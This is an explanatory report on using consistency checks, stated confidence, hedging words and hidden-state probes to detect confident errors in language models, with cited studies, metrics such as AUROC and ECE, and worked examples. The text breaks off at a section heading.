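# Consistency checks on model reasoning as signals of confident error

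## What a confident error is and how its detection is measured

Consistency checks on model reasoning are methods for finding a language model's mistakes by looking for disagreement between its reasoning and its recommendation, between two of its claims, or between several of its answers to the same question. They matter most when a model gives a wrong answer in the same assured tone and with the same stated confidence as a right one, because a reader who cannot verify the answer then has only the rest of the text to judge it by.

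Much of that text is now a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step working that many models write before or alongside the answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, express this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces reasoning T and an answer A. Sometimes A goes against a warning in T. In an asthma case described in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, noted early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

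A *confident error* is a wrong answer or recommendation that the model gives with high stated confidence or without any sign of doubt. Researchers use different tests for confidence. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, count an answer as confident when the model's *verbalised confidence*, its own statement of how likely the answer is to be correct, is at least 80 out of 100. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the answer's wording and define a confident error as incorrect information without appropriate qualification. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for such errors and treat an appropriately hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis for the user to check. The two tests can give different results for the same answer, since a model can state 95% confidence in an answer that it hedges with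 "might" and "possibly". Words that signal doubt, such as these, and words that signal certainty, such as "definitely", are both called *certainty markers*.

### Consistency, faithfulness and correctness

An explanation is consistent if its parts agree with one another and with the answer. It is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Correctness refers to whether the answer is right. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes some of these distinctions in its definition of a reasoning failure, which lists logical coherence and factual correctness as separate things a response can lack.

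*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) includes a toy question that shows how much the properties can diverge. The task is to choose the value of 3! (three factorial, or 1 × 2 × 3) from two options, (A) 3 and (B) 6.

Suppose the user suggests answer A, and the model writes that 3! = 3 and chooses A. The explanation is consistent because the working supports the answer, but the answer is wrong, and the working doesn't mention the suggestion that swayed the model.

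Suppose a tester changes the model's working to 1 × 2 × 3 = 8, and the model still answers 6. The answer is correct, but the working contradicts it and evidently did not produce it, so the explanation is neither consistent nor faithful.

In an invented variant, the model's explanation is faithful, but its answer is wrong and inconsistent with its reasoning. The model writes that it chooses A because the user suggested A, which is the real cause of its choice. It then adds that 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, which contradicts A.

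A consistency check would pass the wrong answer that rests on 3! = 3 and flag the altered working, even though its answer is right. Both kinds of mistake occur in practice, and how useful a check is depends on how often each one happens.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to establish, because the text alone does not show how the model produced its answer. The usual tests edit the input or the reasoning and check how the output changes. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure agreement among outputs, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce a matching answer and explanation through different internal processes. They call this agreement "self-consistency". Most of the literature uses that word for agreement among answers sampled repeatedly from one model on the same question, and this report does the same from here on.

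### What each check compares

The most direct check is for a *reasoning–action mismatch*, where the model's stated reasoning supports a different action from the one it recommends or takes.

Other checks compare claims within the same output. When the claims concern causes and effects, these checks test for *causal coherence*, which means that the claims can all be true together and that they support the conclusion. An answer lacks causal coherence if it attributes a price rise to scarce supply and, a few lines later, to oversupply.

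Testing a cited reason takes at least one more run of the model. If a model cites an applicant's low income as the reason for refusing a loan, a tester can raise the income in the prompt and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the explanation is suspect, but the refusal may still have been right.

Self-consistency checks need no explanation at all. They put the same question to the model several times and compare the answers.

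### Why inconsistency reveals an error and consistency does not rule one out

If two claims are incompatible, a model that outputs both has made at least one mistake. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this to test models when nobody knows the right answer. One of its examples is a football forecast. A team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through that stage. If the model gives it only 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever the results. In general, when inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy a relation P, the correct outputs must satisfy a relation Q, so outputs that violate Q cannot all be right.

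One test of consistency checks used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays above human level. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights does not change who should win. Yet across 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The checks revealed these errors even though no human could have given the correct evaluations.

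The proof does not identify which statement is false, which matters for checks on reasoning. The false statement may be in the trace while the answer is right, as with the working that gives 8 and the answer that gives 6. Many mismatches are also not strict contradictions. "This patient shows signs of respiratory failure" and "this patient can wait until tomorrow" conflict only if one adds the medical rule that such signs call for emergency care, so the alarm is only as reliable as that rule. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they find fewer errors this way. Looser rules would flag more candidates, which a person would have to check.

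Consistency does not show that claims are true, since a false conclusion can follow validly from a false premise. *One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026), a preprint on the foundations of forecasting, makes the same point about probabilities. Forecasts are coherent relative to the probability law that the forecaster assumes, but their accuracy depends on the law that governs events, and coherence alone does not make the two laws match. For example, a gambler who assumes that a loaded die is fair can quote coherent odds on every throw and still lose money.

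Repetition is no safeguard, because a model can also give the same wrong answer every time (a *self-consistent error*).

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examined 150 reasoning traces from a driving model and judged 50 of them unreliable. Of those 50, 43 had a grounding failure (the reasoning did not fit the scene), and only 6 were logically incoherent. A perfect detector of incoherence would therefore have missed 44 of the 50. The traces came from a sample chosen to cover many kinds of scene and manoeuvre, so the proportions describe that benchmark and not driving in general, but they are a reason not to assume that coherent reasoning is sound. Readers may be prone to that assumption, since Wang and colleagues observe that reasoning models write in a more structured and persuasive way, which can make their false statements harder to spot.

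A passed check can still lower the odds of error if right answers pass more often than wrong ones, but it leaves the odds unchanged if both pass equally often. Which case holds for a given model and check can't be deduced, so the pass rates have to be measured.

### Calibration, ranking and error counts

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Lu stresses that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a model that is calibrated on one stream of questions may not be calibrated on another.

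The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. As *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

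Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of them that are correct and conf_b their average confidence. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. It depends only on the order of the signal's values, not their size. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The name comes from another way of computing it, described in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), which plots the share of right answers that clear each possible confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers that clear it, and takes the area under the resulting curve. *How Uncertainty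 Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to calibration measures for comparing signals because the ranking can still be accurate even though models often misjudge the scale when they state a confidence, and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values.

In use, somebody has to pick a threshold and flag the answers on the wrong side of it. Three more measures then apply:

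- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong.
- Recall is the share of all wrong answers that the flag catches.
- The error rate among accepted answers is the share of unflagged answers that are wrong.

Good calibration and good ranking do not imply each other. Yona and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can also rank well and be poorly calibrated. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 reached an AUROC of 0.811 but was severely overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same combination in open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families.

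Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. Confidence scores can be rescaled afterwards to improve calibration, but rescaling cannot separate two answers that have the same score.

Calibration requires some confident errors. If a model is calibrated at 90%, one in ten of its answers at that level is wrong, and all ten have the same confidence score. The problem persists at the top of the scale. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice with a probability, and found that 724 of its 728 Portuguese answers at a confidence of 1.00 were correct. That record is compatible with good calibration, allowing for rounding, but the four wrong answers had the same reported confidence as the correct ones.

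### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 1,000 questions and marks each answer as low or high confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| High | 800 | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

If "low" stands for 40% and "high" for 90%, the model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.75. (A random wrong answer is low and a random right answer high with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The two tie with probability 0.42, and half of that is 0.21.)

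A reviewer who rechecks every low-confidence answer finds 120 of the 200 errors, a recall of 60%. Precision is also 60%, because 120 of the 200 flagged answers are wrong. The review lowers the error rate among accepted answers from 20% to 10%. These figures are respectable, but the reviewer finds none of the 80 confident errors. All answers in the high-confidence group have the same confidence score, so the AUROC within that group is 0.5.

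A reasoning check that caught the same 120 low-confidence errors would have the same recall on the full set but would give the reviewer nothing new. A check must therefore also be scored within the high-confidence group. There, recall is the share of the 80 errors that the check catches, and its precision must beat the 10% expected from flagging answers at random. Pandey and colleagues score within this group when they ask whether any visible feature separates right answers from wrong ones at a confidence of 80 or more.

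If a model reports confidence on a finer scale, another option is to raise the confidence threshold for accepting an answer. Yona and colleagues simulated how many correct answers this would discard. With a well-calibrated signal, an AUROC of 0.71 and an initial error rate of 25%, reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The published AUROCs they reviewed for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Some newer systems do better, but a high AUROC over all answers does not determine how many errors remain among the most confident answers.

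*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports both AUROC and the error rate among high-confidence answers, measuring confidence by the probability each model assigned to its chosen option rather than by verbalised confidence. Mercury Decide and Clef both had an AUROC of 0.865, but among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, Mercury Decide got 77 of 1,042 wrong (7.4%) and Clef got 28 of 832 wrong (3.4%). Kev 4B had the lowest AUROC of the six decision models, 0.784, yet only 3.0% of its answers at that level were wrong, partly because it gave only 199 such answers, while the others each gave roughly 800 to 1,050.

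The high-confidence group is harder to study in accurate models because it contains few errors. In the rheumatology study, GPT-6 Luna made only four errors per language on one set of exam questions, too few to estimate an AUROC even over all its answers.

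## Stated confidence, in numbers and in wording

The easiest way to look for a confident error is to ask the model to state its confidence. Any model that writes text can do this, including closed models whose token probabilities and internal activations outsiders cannot see. How useful the answer is depends on the task, the model and the wording of the request.

### Ways of asking for a number

A model can be asked for its confidence along with the question or after it has answered. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested both timings on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model first gave a short answer with a confidence. In a second call, it was shown that answer and estimated the probability that it was true, a measure known as P(True). The timing mattered for DeepSeek, which got 90.9% of the questions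 right. The confidence it gave with its answers was well calibrated (an ECE of 0.029), but its P(True) averaged only 77.6%, and the ECE rose to 0.133.

Some researchers prompt the model to do more work before it states its confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a plain request for confidence with three longer prompts. One told the model to reason step by step, another asked for a confidence at every step, and the last asked for the model's five best guesses with a confidence for each. Researchers also vary the scale, asking for a percentage, a decimal between 0 and 1, or a label such as "fairly confident".

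If all these formats measured the same thing, they would rank a model's answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) with three formats:

- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
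- a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two and a pass scores zero

Before the experiment, the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between formats, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Numerical confidence and verbal labels correlated at 0.13, verbal labels and the choice to answer or pass at 0.25, and numerical confidence and that choice at −0.07. Under the scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the probability p of being right exceeds two-thirds, because the expected gain is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they stated a confidence of 90 or more.

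Larger and newer models seem steadier, but their stated confidence still changes with the wording of the prompt. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two equivalent ways, once as the probability of being right and once as the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 only because the prompt had changed. The ranking of answers by confidence also changed. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one rewording and to 0.909 with the other, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.920 to 0.944 with the first. Anyone who tunes a threshold on one prompt should therefore retune it after editing the prompt.

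Models sometimes give no usable confidence number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models. On three of five datasets, fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B's responses contained a readable confidence after one rewording of the task.

### When nearly every answer gets the maximum

Many models mostly use the top of the scale, a pattern known as saturation. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical answers (87%) were 90 or higher. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It stated a confidence of exactly 100 for more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. The four models in that test got between 29% and 49% of the questions right.

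Saturation limits AUROC because it produces many tied scores. Since more than half of Gemma's answers were wrong, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.52 even if every score below 100 had been for a wrong answer.

A low calibration error can hide the problem. Ghosh and colleagues show this by splitting the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), into three parts:

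Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within bins, so it measures the same kind of error as ECE, and lower is better. Resolution is how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

On 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, stated confidence on the five-label scale had an ECE of 0.033 after calibration, about half the 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers (lower is better). But its resolution was also half that of agreement, 0.032 against 0.064 (higher is better). The calibrated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy whatever the question, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never rose above 0.50.

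Saturation harms calibration most on hard tasks, where accuracy falls but stated confidence does not. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points on MMLU-Pro for their five main models. On easier tasks, stated confidence was often at least as well calibrated as token probability.

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. With more reasoning effort, the models became more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. Asking them to look for flaws in their own reasoning traces improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one case where it helped, a model gave the wrong year for an art commission with 75% confidence, then lowered this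 to 20% after writing that it had relied on inexact biographical guesses.

### Why trivia and clinical studies disagree

The best published results for stated confidence are very good. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Confidence stated with the answer reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet.

In two clinical studies, by contrast, stated confidence was a weak signal of error. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each in its original form and in two rephrasings. The models averaged 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when wrong. In the preprint *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned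 Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) had 21 models choose between an authentic excerpt from a clinical guideline and a doctored copy. Average confidence was 0.747 for right choices and 0.654 for wrong ones, and only two of the models showed a statistically significant difference.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. The clinical studies compare averages, and similar averages do not imply a useless ranking. In Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a small model working on maths problems averaged 4.87 out of 5 when right and 4.55 when wrong, yet the AUROC was 0.674. If confidence scores roughly follow a bell curve, one can estimate the AUROC from the averages m and standard deviations s:

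AUROC ≈ Φ((m_right − m_wrong) / √(s_right² + s_wrong²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps in the exam study (64.4% against 59.0%), and the formula gives it an AUROC of about 0.60. For the guideline study as a whole, it gives about 0.59. Both figures are rough because real confidence scores bunch at round numbers, but they are far below 0.95. The choice of measure therefore explains little of the difference.

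Sample size explains some of it. DeepSeek made only nine errors on the trivia questions and Sonnet made eight. Each of DeepSeek's errors contributes one-ninth of its AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11. Moving two would lower DeepSeek's trivia result to about 0.73, which is still above the clinical results.

The results also depend on the quality of the answer key. Automatic scoring first marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Sonnet's as wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked these by hand, found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right, and dropped one disputed question. A faulty key can make a confident right answer look like a confident error, so the corrections made stated confidence look more useful. They checked only the answers marked wrong, so they could not have found wrong answers that the scoring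 had accepted.

The tasks also differ in whether they supply plausible wrong answers. A trivia question asks for a name or a date, and a model that doesn't know it may have few plausible answers to give. An exam question lists plausible wrong options, and in the guideline test the wrong option was a copy of the right one with a single dangerous change. But testing factual recall does not guarantee that stated confidence will be a good signal. Kumaran used MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, and stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68 across the two sets.

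Finally, the models come from different generations. The exam study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of that period, and it asked them to divide 100% among four options instead of rating one answer. Under those instructions, GPT-4o was underconfident on average, stating 63% confidence and getting 74% right, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Study | Task | Models | Wrong answers | Result for stated confidence |
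|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Trivia, short free answers | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 and 8 of 99 | AUROC 0.956 and 0.937 |
| Omar and colleagues (2025) | Medical exam questions, four options | 12 older models | 26% to 54% | 76.1% when right, 74.4% when wrong |
| Omar and colleagues (2026) | Authentic or doctored guideline | 21 models | 41% | 0.747 when right, 0.654 when wrong |
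| Kumaran | Multiple-choice facts and exam questions | 4 non-reasoning models | 35% to 71% | AUROC 0.51 to 0.68 |

None of these experiments ran the same models on both trivia and clinical questions, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the model. The pattern in the table suggests caution in assuming that a good result on easy recall will hold for hard choices. Meyer and colleagues also tested longer text by having DeepSeek write 100 biographical claims with a confidence for each. The AUROC was 0.884, but only five claims were false, and one of those had a confidence of at least 0.90.

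Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, report 94.9% confidence on correct radiology answers and 87.8% on dangerous wrong ones. They measured how stable the answer was across repeated samples and didn't ask the models how sure they were, so these figures don't belong in this comparison.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

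Stated confidence may also reflect something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran tested this in two stages. In the first, the model answered a question and then rated its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or on a scale of ten labels, with no hint that a second stage would follow. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a fictitious user or abstain with "I don't know".

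The same confidence scores then had to predict two things, whether the answer was correct and whether the model would abstain. Kumaran calls the difference between the two AUROCs the decision–truth gap:

Δ = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

Four non-reasoning models each answered two question sets, giving eight combinations. The gap for the ten-label scale was positive in all eight and ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. The gap for the 0–100 scale ranged from −0.05 to 0.25. For comparison, Kumaran used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. The gap for this probability was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight combinations, and the probability separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80.

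A positive gap could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off. Its confidence would then predict abstention well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, but its relation to correctness fell almost to chance. Some of that fall follows from the method, since the option probabilities carried most of the information about correctness. The remaining link to abstention is harder to dismiss, because if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, the remainder would contain nothing systematic.

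In four reasoning models, tested on four benchmarks of varying difficulty, stated confidence also tracked the model's decision more closely than the truth. When Kumaran shifted Gemma 4's internal activations along a direction tied to stated confidence, the model's later abstentions changed, which supports a causal link between confidence and abstention.

If this account is right, stated confidence can be expected to miss confident errors, because a model that commits to a wrong answer will also rate it highly. Abstention still gave some warning, since in all eight combinations the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

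### What a probe of the hidden states adds

A model's hidden states (the activations inside the network) can contain information about errors that its stated confidence leaves out. Yuan and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses hidden states to predict whether the answer is wrong. They used logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning trace, training it on 100 maths problems and testing it on 200 others.

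For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.674 for stated confidence and 0.721 for P(True) on the same problems. In 65% of the wrong traces, stated confidence was at least 4 out of 5 but the probe score was above 0.5, so the probe flagged a confident error that stated confidence missed.

The headline figure is the best of several results. Four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on the 200 test problems, and a smaller analysis of Qwen2.5-3B itself (n = 89) gave 0.80 for the same position in the trace.

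The probe may also be detecting hard problems more than wrong answers. To check this, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces per problem and looked at the 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B got right in some traces and wrong in others. Wrong traces still scored 0.55 standard deviations higher, but if the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65.

A second experiment fits the same interpretation. Using the probe to pick one of 12 traces for each problem gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did no better than a random pick. Yuan and colleagues take such failures as evidence that the signal is diagnostic but not causal, meaning that it reflects the quality of the computation but offers no way to improve it. But picking among finished traces only requires ranking them well,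 so the poor results suggest that the probe is much worse at ranking traces for the same problem than at ranking problems.

Ghosh and colleagues give another reason to suspect this. They trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the first layer where it was informative did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question.

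Knowing which problems are hard still helps someone decide what to recheck. The practical obstacle is that a probe requires access to the model's activations and labelled examples to train on.

### Counting words of doubt

A reader without access to a model's activations can still look for certainty markers in its reasoning trace or explanation, which requires no extra data collection. Two common methods are counting words from a fixed list and training a classifier on the text to learn which words are predictive.

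*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) defines a trace's hedging rate as the share of its sentences that contain at least one expression from a fixed list, such as "might", "perhaps", "probably" or "it seems that". The paper applies this measure to two early-2025 models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks. The models solved about 70% of the competition-style maths problems in Omni-MATH. They correctly answered about 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which are expert-level and cover many fields.

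More hedging was weakly correlated with lower accuracy. On Omni-MATH, the correlation was −0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 for DeepSeek and a statistically insignificant −0.04 for Claude. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, these correlations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.65, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.54, respectively.

A fixed list is also imprecise. This one includes "should", "almost" and "often", which can appear in a mathematical argument without expressing doubt. The hedging rate rose with difficulty, from a median of about 10% of sentences on Omni-MATH to 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, so a threshold chosen on one benchmark would flag far too many or too few answers on the other.

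Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, trained classifiers instead. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled what teachers were doing in maths lessons, such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasoning, and wrote a short explanation for each label. They produced 30,300 pairs of label and explanation from about 10,500 utterances. Human coders' labels served as the answer key.

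The classifiers' only input was the explanation, represented as TF-IDF word weights, which are high for words that are frequent in one text and rare across the collection. The best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), reached an F1 score of 0.83 on pairs not used to train it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and here both appear to measure how well the classifier found *correct* labels.

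That choice inflates the score as a measure of error detection. The reported precision (0.807), recall (0.854) and accuracy (81.1%) imply that about 54% of the labels were right, so accepting every label would already give an F1 of about 0.70. The same figures imply that the classifier correctly flagged about 76% of the wrong labels, and that accepting only the labels it classified as correct would cut the error rate from about 46% to 19%. This is a substantial gain, though the study has no stated-confidence scores to compare it with.

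It is less clear how much of the gain comes from signs of doubt. Explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words, and explanations of right ones contained more causal words such as "because" (0.18 against 0.12 per 100 words). But the classifier could also learn topics, since an explanation that mentions a "precise term" probably accompanies one kind of label, and some kinds were much easier to get right than others. Classifiers trained on one kind at a time had F1 scores from 0.46 to 0.86. The classifier may also have been trained on another model's explanation of a test utterance, because four models labelled the same utterances and the test pairs were a random sample.

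One of the paper's examples shows how counting hedging words can mislead. Gemini wrote that a teacher was clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. Ahtisham and colleagues read the phrase as a sign of the model's uncertainty, and the label was indeed wrong. But "might not" here describes the idea being discussed in the classroom, and a word count would score it as doubt whether or not the model was uncertain.

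### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

A check based on uncertainty markers is easier to reuse if a model's "probably" signals the same degree of doubt in every task, even if people use the word differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models used such markers consistently across 11 datasets.

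They first estimated the model's confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and computing the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given marker. If sentences with "I think" average 0.7 on one dataset, the marker's value for that dataset is 0.7, and the question is whether that value holds on other datasets.

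Within a dataset, the values were fairly stable. When Liu and Cohan used them to predict the confidence of new sentences from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. For sentences from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26.

The order of the markers appeared more consistent across datasets for most models, but much of that consistency depended on counting the absence of any hedge as a marker. Without that category, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it did not change for Qwen3-1.7B. So for many of the models, the distinction between hedging and not hedging is dependable, but the choice of "perhaps" over "probably" adds little that carries over to a new task.

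These results concern the model's agreement with itself and not its accuracy. A marker could track agreement perfectly and still miss a self-consistent error.

### Why doubt tells more than certainty

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that words expressing uncertainty tracked accuracy much more consistently than words expressing confidence. Words such as "guess", "stuck", "possibly" and "probably" were associated with lower accuracy for both models on both benchmarks. Among words associated with higher accuracy, only "so" was consistent, and its effect was small enough that it could be due to chance. The others were mostly mathematical terms such as "equation" and "substitute", which reflect the models' better results on maths questions rather than certainty.

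One likely reason is that models write most sentences without hedges, whether or not the content is true, so a confident phrase is only weak evidence that an answer is right. A word like "stuck" is rarer and tends to follow a specific event, such as a failed attempt.

Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and it hedges in 5% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. That makes 40 hedged answers of each kind, so a hedged answer is wrong half the time, compared with 20% for all answers. Of the 920 answers without a hedge, 160 are wrong, or 17%, which is only slightly below the overall rate. A check that flags only hedged answers would therefore miss 160 of the 200 errors, or four-fifths of them.

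Wording can be a worse signal in real traces. In the maths traces that Yuan and colleagues examined, hedging language appeared in at most 1% of traces, whether right or wrong, so counting hedges could do almost nothing to tell them apart. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the first reasoning step did little better, with an AUROC of 0.59, while a probe of the hidden state at that step reached 0.79. A stronger text classifier, or one that saw the whole trace, might narrow the gap.

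Whether counting hedges helps detect confident errors depends on how those errors are defined. If a confident error is a wrong answer worded without hedges, its hedge count is always zero, so the count cannot separate it from an unhedged right answer. If it is a wrong answer given with a high stated confidence number, the wording can still help.

The results on Humanity's Last Exam nearly test that second case. DeepSeek and Claude were right about 9% of the time, with calibration errors of 78 and 85 percentage points, so their average stated confidence must have been around 87% and 94%. Nearly all their errors were therefore confident by the numerical definition. Hedging in the trace only weakly distinguished these errors from the few right answers for DeepSeek, and hardly did so for Claude. Individual words such as "guess" and "stuck" were more informative than the overall rate of hedging,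 but Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose those words using the same answers on which they measured the effect, so it is unknown how well the words would work on new questions.

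## Checking whether the recommendation follows from the reasoning

A check for reasoning–action mismatch uses the content of the reasoning, which counting hedges ignores, and needs no confidence score. It might therefore separate a right answer from a wrong one even when the model's confidence in both is the same.

### The procedure, applied to a triage answer

In an invented example, a 70-year-old man who takes a blood thinner hits his head. A few hours later he has a headache and has vomited, and he asks a chatbot how soon he needs care. The model writes that blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely, that his symptoms can be early signs of it, and that only an immediate scan can rule it out. It then recommends seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, with 90% confidence. The check has five steps:

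1. **Separate the reasoning from the recommendation.** The reasoning is the three claims about bleeding, and the recommendation is the visit within 24 to 48 hours. The tester also fixes a list of possible actions: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now.
2. **Hide the recommendation.** The tester removes it, along with the stated confidence and any sentence that gives the recommendation away, such as "this can wait a day".
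3. **Infer the supported action.** A person or a second model reads the remaining text and picks an action from the list, or "cannot tell". Here the text calls for an immediate scan, so the reader picks the emergency department.
4. **Compare the two actions.** The model's recommendation is one level less urgent than the reader's choice.
5. **Flag the mismatch.** A clinician then looks at the case to find out whether the reasoning or the recommendation is wrong.

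Hiding the recommendation stops the reader from interpreting ambiguous reasoning to fit it. Ideally the reader doesn't see the patient's question at this stage either, because a reader with medical knowledge could answer it directly, which would turn the check into a second opinion. If the reader is a model, the result also depends on how reliable a judge it is.

### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

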